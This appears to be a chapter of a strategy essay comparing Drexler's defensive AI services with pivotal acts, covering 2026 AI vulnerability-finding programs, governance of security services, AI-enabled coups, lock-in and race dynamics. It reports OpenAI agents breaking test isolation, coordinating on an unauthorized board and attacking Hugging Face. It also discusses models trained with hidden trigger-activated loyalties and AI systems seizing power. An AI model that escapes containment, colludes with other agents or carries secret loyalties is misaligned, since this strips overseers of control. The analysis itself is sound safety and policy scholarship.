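Some critics think Anthropic exaggerated the number of useful discoveries. In May it had 23,019 possible flaws, but outside security firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them. The firms confirmed about 91 percent of those, though Help Net Security reports a warning that they were probably not a random sample. The model also overrated the danger of some flaws. Of the eight published flaws it rated critical, only one kept that rating after independent scoring and the maintainers' review. One of the other seven could be exploited only by an attacker who already had privileged access.

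Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, gives a harsher verdict in the company's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of individual findings, compared with 629 in its summary. He also reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor, and the maintainer had not yet decided about the other nine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings."

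A false report takes up the defender's time even if it does no direct harm. Suppose a maintainer can check ten reports a week. If nine are real, the maintainer can start on nine repairs, but if only four are real, most of the week goes to checking false reports. A service that finds flaws can therefore slow down repairs unless it also gets better at checking its own work.

Garrity also found that attackers had used only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. He takes this as evidence that the danger was overstated. It could also mean that developers repaired these flaws before attackers could use them, or that few attackers yet had an AI able to use them. Whichever explanation is right, the defenses haven't faced many of the attacks they were meant to stop.

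### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious known attack by AI agents during this period was the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a hacking test. OpenAI and METR published reports on it in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

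About 500 agents stayed out of the attack, but it went ahead, which casts some doubt on Drexler's hope that many AI systems can keep one another in check. The developers had also meant to keep the agents apart, much as he recommends. But the test involved only hacking agents, so it provides little evidence about his other precautions, such as rewarding some systems for reporting faults.

The incident also shows how long people can take to notice an error. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI worked out on July 20, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents were probably responsible. The incident passed the earlier test for a correctable step, because the harm was limited and nine days was soon enough. An agent that spent those nine days copying itself to other companies' computers would have been much harder to stop.

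OpenAI then tightened its security and temporarily suspended some of its work with Astra, according to famesystems' *Cybersecurity & Protection*. The break-in is evidence that a leading developer could not reliably keep its agents within a test, and customers who give such agents access to a hospital's network would face the same problem. The break-in isn't evidence that Daybreak itself failed, because GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model OpenAI offers to defenders, wasn't involved.

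### What carries over from software

Software is probably the easiest thing to defend with AI services. A developer can write a patch once and send it to millions of machines, and people can often restore damaged data from a backup. If a service designs a vaccine against an engineered virus, people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to each patient, and deaths from the virus can't be reversed. Building interceptors against drones also takes factories, materials and time.

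If repairs lagged this badly for software, which can be copied for free, we should expect physical defenses to take even longer, as Drexler's predicted order of events also implies. But the causes of delay would differ. Monitoring gene synthesis means watching a limited number of machines and suppliers, which might be easier than repairing hundreds of thousands of flaws. The difficulty there is getting every country to take part.

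Patching is also the least ambitious kind of software defense. Many of the flaws on Anthropic's list are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data where it shouldn't. Rewriting the program in a language that prevents such errors would remove nearly all of them at once, including those nobody has found. Anthropic says models like Mythos Preview can help with this, and its August fund for open-source security is partly meant to support defenses against whole classes of attack. Drexler prefers software with mathematical proofs that it is secure, which would go further. The 2026 defense programs mostly tested how fast people can patch old software, so they are weaker evidence of how well AI could replace it.

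### Which premises gain support

The evidence best supports Drexler's claim that AI services can strengthen defenses. Even if the critics are right about many of the reports, Mozilla and others repaired flaws that people had overlooked for years. The evidence is more mixed for his claim that defenses could become very strong if nobody opposed them. Hardly anyone opposed these repairs, but they were still slow because too few people were available to make them. AI systems that could reliably check and write patches might remove that obstacle, but the curl reports suggest that current systems can't yet do this.

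The trial gives little support to his claim that services will come well before dangerous agents. Anthropic created the head start by withholding a model that could already both attack and defend, and the Hugging Face break-in happened about three months into that head start. His claim that strong defenses can restrain dangerous agents remains almost untested, because the defenses were unfinished and the strongest attackers had only begun to appear.

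Some of the evidence supports Yudkowsky's claim that dangerous abilities spread quickly even when the leaders hold back. Anthropic's restraint delayed public access to Mythos Preview's abilities by only about five months, if GLM-5.3 was as strong as the company's researchers thought. The delay was still useful, because people spent it making repairs. The episode also supports Yudkowsky's view that an AI strong enough to help much won't be passively safe. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to keep people from misusing such models and potentially causing severe harm.

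The cyber defense example doesn't support Yudkowsky's further claim that an AI able to end the danger could also kill everyone. These models found more flaws than human experts could have found in the same time, and even when OpenAI's agents got out of their test, the harm was survivable. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that repairing browsers doesn't stop anyone from building a world-destroying AI, so none of this came close to a pivotal act. The case against his claim would be stronger if AI systems whose failures people could survive also did most of the work on defenses against engineered pandemics and armed drones.

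## Who would direct the security services

The restricted releases of 2026 already let two companies decide who gets the best tools for protecting software. Drexler's finished security services would give whoever directed them far more power. He wants them to be impartial, but he would also give them "arbitrarily large advantages" over attackers, and they would have to act against people who refused to cooperate.

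Whoever commands the security services could gain what Bostrom calls a superpower, an ability far beyond that of everyone else combined. Drexler would prevent a rogue agent from gaining one by making the defenders much stronger, but if all the defenders take orders from one office, that office can overpower everyone else.

This could happen even if the services had no goals of their own. In the warehouse example, officials could cut chip deliveries to a building whose occupants refused an inspection. The same officials could cut off an opposition newspaper's paper and electricity by adding its printing works to the list of suspect buildings. Each order would be a bounded task, and the services would be working as designed when they carried it out.

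### People keep the strategic decisions

In section 27 of his report, Drexler argues that people have little reason to hand strategy over to AI. An AI that could make excellent strategic decisions could suggest several excellent options instead, and a leader short of time could skim the list and make a gut choice. Giving up control would bring more risk and less benefit at higher levels of decision-making, so he expects senior people to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", perhaps because more powerful people have stopped trusting them.

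This is a reasonable argument against expecting rule by AI, but it also suggests that the people in charge of the services won't want to give them up. Anyone who commanded the strongest services in the world would have nobody more powerful to answer to.

Drexler does not predict how many people would direct the security services. In section 34, he says that automated AI research is compatible with many independent developers. But if one developer's private tools kept speeding up its progress, its lead could grow until it had most of the strong capabilities. He sees uses for either outcome. A single developer would make central control easier, while dividing complementary abilities among several would make them depend on one another and let each see more of what the others were doing.

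He also says that who owns the systems has little to do with how they divide their tasks. Dividing the work might therefore prevent any single AI from becoming too powerful, but it would not limit an organization that owned all the services.

Drexler has three objections to letting a superintelligent AI rule the world. He thinks nobody could define human values in a way that most people would accept, nobody could build a system that people would trust to apply them, and powerful opponents would try to stop the AI from taking control. These objections also apply to a human director, though less strongly. A security service needs rules about weapons and inspections, which are easier to agree on than a complete account of human values.

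### Four possible directors

Control here means being able to give the services orders that they will carry out. Legitimacy means that the people subject to those orders have good reason to accept them, even when they dislike the result. Entrenchment means that those people can no longer undo the arrangement without unreasonable difficulty or harm.

A director could have one of these without the others. A popular elected government might have legitimacy but lose control to a contractor that had built a backdoor into its services. A dictator might have complete control until a lost war brought down the regime.

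| Director | Who controls the services | Why others might accept the orders | What could undo the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Executives, and anyone who can alter the models | Customers agreed to a contract | Courts and police, while they are stronger than the company |
| One state | Its government or military commanders | Citizens may be able to vote, but foreigners can't | Elections at home, or a strong rival abroad |
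| A coalition | Member governments, jointly or each on its own territory | Members took part in the decision | Members leave and take their equipment with them |
| An international body | Its council and staff, if states hand over the equipment | Every state has some say | A vote, if the body would obey it |

A company's contracts bind only the people who signed them. If a company inspected every suspicious warehouse in the world, most of the owners would not be its customers and could not choose another inspector. A state would have a similar problem abroad, because services that protect the whole world have to act in places where nobody voted for its government.

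An international body would have the best claim to legitimacy, but it would also be the hardest to give real control. If each state kept the equipment on its own soil, the body could only make requests. States that handed over their equipment might create what Bostrom calls a singleton, and a country that later regretted joining could be unable to leave.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many people. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners sent tanks into Moscow, but their coup collapsed within days, partly because elite KGB troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove the need for such troops.

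The simplest danger is that a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to 90 percent. (Real soldiers watch one another and often join whichever side seems to be winning, so the first figure is too low.)

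AI systems could also have secret loyalties. An executive might train a model to serve the public until it receives a certain signal, and then to serve the executive. A government that bought this model for its security services would appear to control those services. Since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, the hidden loyalty could pass into later models.

The remaining danger is that a few people at a leading developer or in a government might have exclusive access to much stronger AI than anyone else has, especially if progress is fast. They could use it to plan strategy, develop weapons or hack into military systems before outsiders understood what it could do.

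Drexler's services would have nearly all the abilities needed to stage a coup. Solving the alignment problem would not remove this danger, because a system that reliably did what its operator wanted would be more useful to the plotters than one that might refuse. Developers would therefore have to build systems that refuse some orders, even from their legitimate commanders.

### How long a bad arrangement could last

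Past dictatorships have ended because leaders died, heirs quarreled, soldiers deserted or foreign enemies won. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022, on the Forethought website), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of these causes. An AI official need not age, and an institution could store many copies of its goals and compare them regularly. With three copies, it could repair one corrupted copy from the other two. If each copy had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, the chance of two or more becoming corrupted in the same year would be about three in a million.

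An institution like this would still need protection from outside enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years. This complicates any attempt to solve the problem by bringing in more countries, because a coalition of nearly every major power would have more legitimacy than a single state but would also come closest to meeting those conditions.

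In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his blog series arguing that this may be the most important century in history. He calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report supports it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail, but it assumes that people can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals they are given, and nobody has run such an institution even for a decade. Lock-in would still be a worry if it didn't last millions of years, because a regime that lasted 200 years would outlive everyone who had agreed to it.

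### The case for strong policing

People might have good reason to accept powerful security services despite these dangers. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (helpful) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, unless that civilization is unusually well organized. For example, physicists might have discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. If only one person in a million wanted to use one, that would be about 8,000 people today.

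Bostrom says the world is in a "semi-anarchic default condition". He means that governments cannot reliably stop small groups from secretly doing something illegal, that countries cannot reliably solve problems that need everyone's cooperation, and that people have a wide range of motives, including some very destructive ones. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. In one remedy he imagines, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and AI would monitor the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious.

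Bostrom does not recommend building this system now. He argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to want the ability to build it, but warns that preparing for "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it. Drexler's warehouse inspections would be much less intrusive because they measure supplies and don't record everyone's conversations, though they might not be enough against a weapon that someone could make in a kitchen.

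The economist Robin Hanson replied that people who look for overlooked benefits of stronger government should also look for overlooked harms. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, had described one such harm in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that totalitarian governments are less stable when their subjects and officials can compare them with freer and richer countries, and that a world government would leave no such countries. David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) raises the separate concern that complicated and tightly connected systems make civilization more fragile. A single worldwide security network would be one more system whose failure could affect everyone at once.

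These criticisms don't refute Bostrom's hypothesis. If a black ball appeared, a world with weak policing might be destroyed before tyranny became a problem. But his argument is about how much policing the world might need, and it would apply equally whether a parliament or a dictator directed it.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments faced a similar problem in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American report, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. The report expressed doubt that inspectors alone could stop countries from cheating. The authority would spread the plants among many countries, so if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have a warning and plants of their own.

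Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones first, and insisted on keeping the veto.

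The authority would have been international in form, but the United States and its friends usually had a majority at the United Nations. The Soviet government could expect them to decide whom to punish, so it had little reason to regard the decisions as legitimate. It also knew that American scientists would still know how to make more bombs after the United States handed over its bombs. American officials had good reasons for caution too, since the Soviet Union was secretly working on its own bomb. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but nobody carried it out, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

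A country that led in AI would also have to decide when to hand its services over to a shared authority. It would have to trust an untested institution if it handed them over early, and other countries would have to trust it if it waited. The bargain is harder with AI than with nuclear technology because a country could give the authority its best model and secretly keep a copy, whereas uranium plants are large and few.

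### Who should hold a shutdown capability

Critch accepts that humanity should be able to destroy computing hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was developing one unsafely. Pulse devices like those in his "AI immune system" would be one way to do this. He prefers tools aimed at hardware to explosives or brainwashing campaigns, which would harm much else. But he doesn't think AGI developers should be the ones planning to build such tools.

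One of his reasons is that a developer would probably use its own AGI for the job, and the AGI might be deceptive or misaligned in ways its makers didn't understand. He also expects trouble inside the company. It would have to hire people who were willing to be hostile toward the rest of the world. As it grew and staff came and went, employees would start to distrust new colleagues with more ordinary opinions, fearing that they might betray the plan. If the company did acquire a powerful technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. (Critch's concern about how frightened rivals would behave is a separate matter.)

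Keeping the shutdown devices away from developers would also remove a conflict of interest, because a company that could disable other people's hardware might judge its most successful competitor unsafe for commercial reasons. But officials might still not control the devices in practice. If they relied on a company's AI to identify which data center had a rogue agent, and that AI had a secret loyalty, it could choose the target.

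### Ways to restrain the directors

Dividing authority is the most obvious remedy. Suppose five directors vote on every major order. Each has an independent 10 percent chance of supporting an abusive order and a 10 percent chance of refusing a necessary one.

| Votes needed | Chance that an abusive order passes | Chance that a necessary order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
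| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring a majority does well on both counts, but only because the directors in this example vote independently. If three of them always voted with the same powerful ally, as the Soviet Union feared in 1946, that ally would decide everything. A director with physical possession of the equipment could also ignore the vote.

Dividing ownership of the equipment gives better protection. In the earlier example, defenders with an ability of 5,000 faced a rogue agent with an ability of 1,000. Suppose ten organizations each own 500 of that 5,000. If beating the agent takes 2.5 times its ability, any five of them can do it, and no five can overpower the other five. If it takes four times the agent's ability, eight have to take part, and those eight could easily dominate the other two. So divided ownership works well when defense is fairly easy, but the group providing the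 defense will look more like a world government as the advantage it needs grows.

If the directors' authority expired on a set date, they would have to ask for it again. The Roman Republic limited dictators to six months, and this worked for centuries, until Sulla won a civil war and became dictator with no time limit in 82 BC. Sixteen parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance after the September 11 attacks, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. People tend to renew emergency powers while they are still afraid, and fear of rogue AI might last for decades.

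Somebody would also have to enforce an expiry date. Engineers could make the services stop working unless several countries supplied new digital keys every year, and this limit would be harder to ignore than a law. But the world's defenses could then shut down if the countries disagreed about renewal. A rogue agent would also know the date in advance.

Outside auditors could find abuses in the record of orders, such as officials cutting off a newspaper's electricity, provided the officials couldn't alter the record. Secret loyalties are much harder to find by testing. If the hidden signal that triggered one consisted of six words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10²⁴ possible signals, and trying a billion a second would take about 32 million years. Auditors would do better to examine how developers trained the model and who could change it. They would also need someone who could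 act on their findings. The voluntary White House accord calls for outside auditors, but a company that ignored their advice would break no law.

The most ambitious remedy is to build defenses that limit what their own operators can do. The city could use interceptors proven, as described earlier, never to leave the city limits, so no mayor could send them to attack a neighboring town. Inspection services could apply the same rules to the directors' warehouses as to everyone else's, and refuse any order that lacked a court's approval. Such limits fit Drexler's hope for defenses that threaten nobody.

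Software restrictions work less well for surveillance, because a list of what every factory receives is just as useful for blackmail as for defense. The directors could also remove the restrictions if they were able to update the software. But if nobody can update it, the first programmers' mistakes can't be fixed and the defenses can't adapt to new attacks. Requiring many independent parties to approve each update seems the best compromise, though it brings back the risk that a necessary change won't be approved.

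### Would a pivotal act be worse?

A pivotal act would probably give control to fewer people than Drexler's services would. Several governments could eventually oversee those services, but a laboratory that had to act before it lost a lead of a few months would leave the decision to a handful of people. The laboratory would have no time to appoint independent directors, and an outside auditor might warn its competitors.

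Those people might not be in control either. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that human plotters would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI to take power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. A group that only wanted to save the world would have the same weakness.

The act would also have less legitimacy. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the public to consider any pivotal act he knows of, so the group would have to act without people's consent. Survivors might approve afterward if they learned that everyone would otherwise have died, but most would have to take the group's word for it.

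A pivotal act could do better than Drexler's AI services on one count, the risk of entrenchment. Suppose a laboratory destroys the world's AI hardware and is then meant to shut down its own AI, but there is a 30 percent chance that it keeps the AI running and uses it to rule. Drexler's services would have to run for as long as the danger lasted, under a succession of leaders. If each year there were a 1 percent chance that someone gained control of the services and used them to rule permanently, the total risk would pass 30 percent after 36 years and reach 63 percent after a century. These figures are invented, and good restraints might bring the annual risk far below 1 percent. The pivotal act loses its advantage if people can rebuild the hardware and the laboratory has to keep its AI running to stop them. The laboratory would then be directing a permanent security service, without the treaty,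 voters or rival owners that might have restrained it.

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not conquer the world or use force to stop the Soviet bomb program. This is mildly reassuring about how people use a temporary advantage, but the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and could not be sure they would win a war. A group whose AI could disable every rival laboratory in an afternoon would have much less reason to hold back.

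## How rivals respond to an announced plan

A group that planned to disable every rival laboratory in an afternoon would have to keep the plan secret until it acted. Drexler's defenses would take years to build, largely in public. Rivals could use those years to build weapons, hide their computers or attack the program. Drexler's argument, in his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, assumes that they don't. One of its four premises is that "unopposed preparation" makes strong defenses possible.

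Drexler expects people to oppose an open bid for power. A commenter on *Drexler on AI Risk* reports that he said in a talk that leaders with AI services won't try to take over the world, because there is a serious risk that others would stop them. But a worldwide security service might look much like a takeover to people in other countries.

### Why defenses frighten people

It is harder for a country to protect itself without alarming others than it is for a householder, whose window bars alarm only burglars. This problem is called the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gives the example of Britain, which once needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. A navy that strong could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

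Two countries can therefore end up in an arms race even if both would prefer peace. Jervis compares them to hunters who can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Every hunter would rather eat stag than rabbit, but one who suspects that another is about to chase a rabbit does better to catch one too. Countries have an extra reason for suspicion, because today's peaceful leaders can't bind their successors.

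How severe the dilemma becomes depends on two variables. One is whether attack or defense has the advantage. Suppose each country can offset a dollar of its rival's new weapons by spending 50 cents. If one adds $100 million of weapons, the other answers with $50 million, the first answers with $25 million, and their total spending never passes $200 million. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.20 instead, each move is larger than the last, and the tenth costs more than $500 million. Jervis also asks whether striking first gives a country an advantage. Most European leaders believed in 1914 that it did, so each side hurried to attack once war seemed likely, but trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong.

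The other variable is whether outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, peaceful countries can recognize each other, and they get a warning when a neighbor starts buying weapons suited to attack. Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't tell defense from attack | Most dangerous: even peaceful countries may strike first | Countries alarm each other, but all can be fairly safe |
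| Outsiders can tell | Countries can arm without alarming others, but aggression may still succeed | Safest |

Drexler hopes to reach the safest of these worlds. Jervis defines a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep enemies out of a country's territory but can't be used to enter theirs. A fortress fits this definition, but many weapons are ambiguous. For example, Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles could only hit Israeli planes that came within range, but Egypt couldn't have attacked Israel in 1973 without the missiles.

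A global security service can't meet the definition as a whole, because it has to reach rogue agents wherever somebody builds them, including in countries that don't want its help. Some parts of it come much closer than others:

| Part of the service | What else its owner could do with it | Likely response from a rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Software with proofs of security | Very little | Copy it |
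| Interceptors that can't leave one city | Protect the city during a war its own government starts | Little alarm, unless they can stop nuclear missiles |
| Monitoring of factories and gene synthesis | Find military targets and steal trade secrets | Limit or refuse inspections |
| Devices that disable computers abroad | Shut down a rival's economy or army | Strong opposition |
| Factories that can mass-produce defenses | Mass-produce weapons | Build similar factories |

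The premise that rivals won't oppose preparation is plausible for secure software but much less plausible for enforcement abroad. Jervis also warns that a country made invulnerable by being stronger than nearly everyone else has a safe base from which to exploit them. Drexler's defenders would be in that position if they all belonged to a single country.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced research into a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. The research became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American attack.

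This accusation made sense even if the shield would let many missiles through, because it could still protect a country that attacked first. Suppose the Soviet Union had 1,000 missiles and the shield could stop 200. If the Soviets attacked first, 800 missiles would get through. But if the Americans attacked first and destroyed 850 on the ground, the shield could stop the remaining 150. American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about the Soviet Union's own missile defenses.

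Most writing about SDI relies on American sources, as Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* reconstructs the Soviet government's response from the papers of a senior Communist Party adviser on the defense industry. At first the government changed little apart from its diplomacy. In July 1985, it approved two large research programs, one on ground-based missile defense and one on space weapons, to prepare the technology for a layered Soviet shield by 1995.

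Fear of SDI was only part of the reason. Most of the projects already existed, and the Soviet defense industry used the American program to win more support for them, even though a government commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000. That same year, Velikhov told journalists that his country would not get involved in adventures of that kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*. People who announce a defensive program today may likewise learn little from their rivals' public statements, and may strengthen whoever profits from an arms race.

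By 1987, Soviet engineers had cheaper countermeasures. They could spin a missile so that a laser didn't heat one spot for long, shorten the time its engines burned, or give it eight separate second stages so that the shield faced many targets early in the flight. They could also attack the orbiting stations, which a Soviet general quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Officer Details Ways to Defeat SDI* called the shield's most vulnerable link. SDI's supporters thought such claims were greatly exaggerated, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Many Problems in Countering a U.S. Strategic Defense System* (1985). The United States never built the shield, so nobody found out who was right.

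The program made disarmament harder for a while. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the Soviet Union offered large cuts in its missiles, then withdrew the offer when the United States refused to limit SDI. A year later the Soviet Union had effectively dropped the issue, and the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. Some historians credit SDI with forcing the Soviet Union to give way, but Podvig thinks that confidence in the cheap countermeasures let Soviet leaders go ahead with arms reductions, and that SDI mainly encouraged the hard-liners.

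This history is somewhat reassuring for Drexler's plan, since the Soviet Union didn't attack American laboratories and both countries had years to negotiate. But Soviet leaders calmed down because they expected the shield to fail. Drexler's defenses would have to work against superintelligent attackers, and a rival who believed they would work wouldn't have that reason to calm down. Reagan openly aimed his program at Soviet missiles. A program aimed at rogue AI would be less threatening if its builders could convincingly keep it separate from defenses against other countries' nuclear weapons.

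### The effects of an intention

Critch argues that a company would do harm merely by intending to shut down its rivals, long before it was able to. Other companies would expect only one winner, so they would race to keep some control over the future and to apply their own ideas about safety. Their staff would also fear being injured, since an operation to destroy hardware might go wrong. Both effects would make rivals more desperate and more willing to take risks. Secrecy probably wouldn't prevent this, since employees change jobs and take what they know with them.

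Announcing a defensive program could cause some of this too. Rival companies have little reason to fear an interceptor that can't leave its city, but they would have strong reason to race if the program let one company decide which AI projects could continue. The distrust that Critch expects among the company's own staff should be a smaller problem, because people building defenses openly have no hostile plan for a new colleague to expose.

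Critch expects pressure to act early inside such a company. An open program would also shift that pressure to its competitors, who may have to attack before the builders finish the shield.

### When sabotage pays

A simple inequality describes the competitors' decision. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage works, *p* the chance that the plan would otherwise succeed, *L* the rival's loss if it does, and *c* the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation. The rival gains from sabotage if

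*s* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

With *s* = 0.5, *p* = 0.4, *L* = 100 and *c* = 15, the left side is 20, which is greater than *c*, so the rival attacks. A credible guarantee that halved the rival's loss would reduce the left side to 10, and the rival would not attack.

The decision can change as the work goes on. The plan becomes more likely to succeed, but its builders also have time to protect it:

| Stage of the program | *s* | *p* | *s* × *p* × *L* | Does the rival attack? |
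|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | No |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20 | Yes |
| Late | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | No |

In this example, the program is in the most danger halfway through, when rivals take it seriously and can still stop it. A pivotal act would pass through the same stages, perhaps within months, while Drexler's program might spend years in the middle one. A rival who looked ahead might also attack early, accepting a small loss to avoid facing a finished program it could no longer stop.

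Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy proposed in 2025, argue that once states understand what AI means for national security, each will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens it. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter everyone from trying to dominate the world with AI, as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack. They also want governments to secure their own supplies of chips and drones, and to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors.

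The comparison with nuclear weapons has weaknesses. Early-warning systems can detect a missile launch within minutes, but a government may not know whether a foreign data center is training a chatbot or a system that designs weapons. It would have to guess *p*, and might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. A country that expected sabotage could bury its data centers or keep copies of its models elsewhere, which would lower *s*. Sabotage that only delays a project by three months also prevents much less harm than ending the project would.

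In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks current methods for making AI follow instructions deserve perhaps ten times as much investment, but won't work for superintelligence. The threat of mutual sabotage might delay superintelligence, but someone would still have to use that time to find better methods.

Mowshowitz also expects AI to soon automate attacks on every kind of computer system, including the old ones that critical infrastructure often depends on. If this raised *s* from 0.5 to 0.8 in the middle of the program, the rival would attack even after the guarantee, because 0.8 × 0.4 × 50 is 16. If the builders instead reduced *s* to 0.3 by improving security, the left side would be 12 and the rival would hold back without any guarantee. Drexler expects secure software to arrive before the physical defenses, so it could protect the program during its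 most dangerous stage.

### Two versions of a race

Rivals may prefer racing to sabotage. yefreitor's forum post *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* examines a game between two equally capable developers who each decide whether to accelerate. Any project that accelerates has a chance *p* (not the *p* in the sabotage inequality) of causing a catastrophe, which is worth −1 to both. The present situation is worth 0. If there is no catastrophe, the first developer to build a friendly AI gets *u*₁ and the other gets a smaller amount, *u*₂. When both accelerate, each is equally likely to be first, so each can expect the average, *u* = (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2.

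In the first version, the winner performs a pivotal act and immediately stops the loser. The world then runs the risk only once, even if both accelerate, and each developer's expected payoff is

(1 − *p*)*u* − *p*.

In the second version nobody can stop the other project. The world has to survive both, and the payoff becomes

(1 − *p*)²*u* − [1 − (1 − *p*)²].

The post gives these payoffs in a rescaled form and warns that its author didn't check the algebra carefully, but the algebra is correct. For an example, multiply everything by 100 and let *p* = 0.3, *u*₁ = 40 and *u*₂ = 20. One developer's payoffs are:

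| Developer's choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates, and the winner stops the loser | Rival accelerates, and both projects run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −16 | −16 |
| Accelerate | −2 | −9 | −36 |

If the winner will stop the loser, a developer whose rival accelerates should accelerate too, because its payoff is then −9 instead of −16. Joining the race adds no danger and gives the developer a chance of winning. Like Jervis's hunters, both developers prefer to hold back, but neither will if it expects the other to race. If both projects would keep running, each developer does better by holding back, whether or not the other races.

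So a believable plan for a pivotal act can start a race that developers would otherwise have been too afraid to enter. But this result depends on the size of the prize. If *u*₁ were 50, accelerating alone would be worth 5, and one developer would be tempted to race even without a pivotal act. When both developers accelerate, the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if the winner stops the loser with a successful pivotal act, compared with 51 percent without one.

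Defenses could encourage racing too. If Drexler's services contained two out of three failures, *p* would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, and the expected payoff for a developer who accelerated alone would rise from −2 to 26. But even if both developers accelerated and neither could stop the other, the chance of catastrophe would be only 19 percent. People might therefore be safer overall even if feeling protected led them to take more risks.

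Yefreitor's developers can't skip safety precautions to move faster. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let each team decide how much safety to give up for speed. They find that adding teams, or making the teams more hostile to one another, can increase the danger. Surprisingly, giving the teams more information about each other's abilities can also increase it. A team that learns it has a close competitor may drop precautions it would otherwise have kept.

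*Pause from Behind* describes a race to superintelligence in which the developer who is behind may do best to stop and credibly tell the leader so. Suppose the follower has only a 10 percent chance of winning. If it keeps racing, the leader has to hurry, and the winning AI has a 40 percent chance of killing everyone. If it stops, the leader can take its time, and the risk falls to 10 percent. Suppose also that the follower values its own victory at 100, the leader's at 60 and extinction at 0. Racing is then worth 0.6 × (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 60), or about 38, while stopping is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54. The follower would race only if it valued the leader's victory at less than about 17. Its decision to race, like a decision to sabotage the leader, therefore depends partly on how it expects the leader to treat the losers.

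### Announce it, hide it or share it

The builders could try to avoid these reactions by keeping the program secret. If rivals have a 30 percent chance each year of discovering it, a one-year project has a 70 percent chance of staying hidden, but a ten-year project has less than a 3 percent chance. Secrecy is therefore much more useful for a quick pivotal act than for Drexler's defenses. Secrecy also makes discovery worse, because a rival who found a hidden "defensive" program would have good reason to doubt that description. Jervis points out that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

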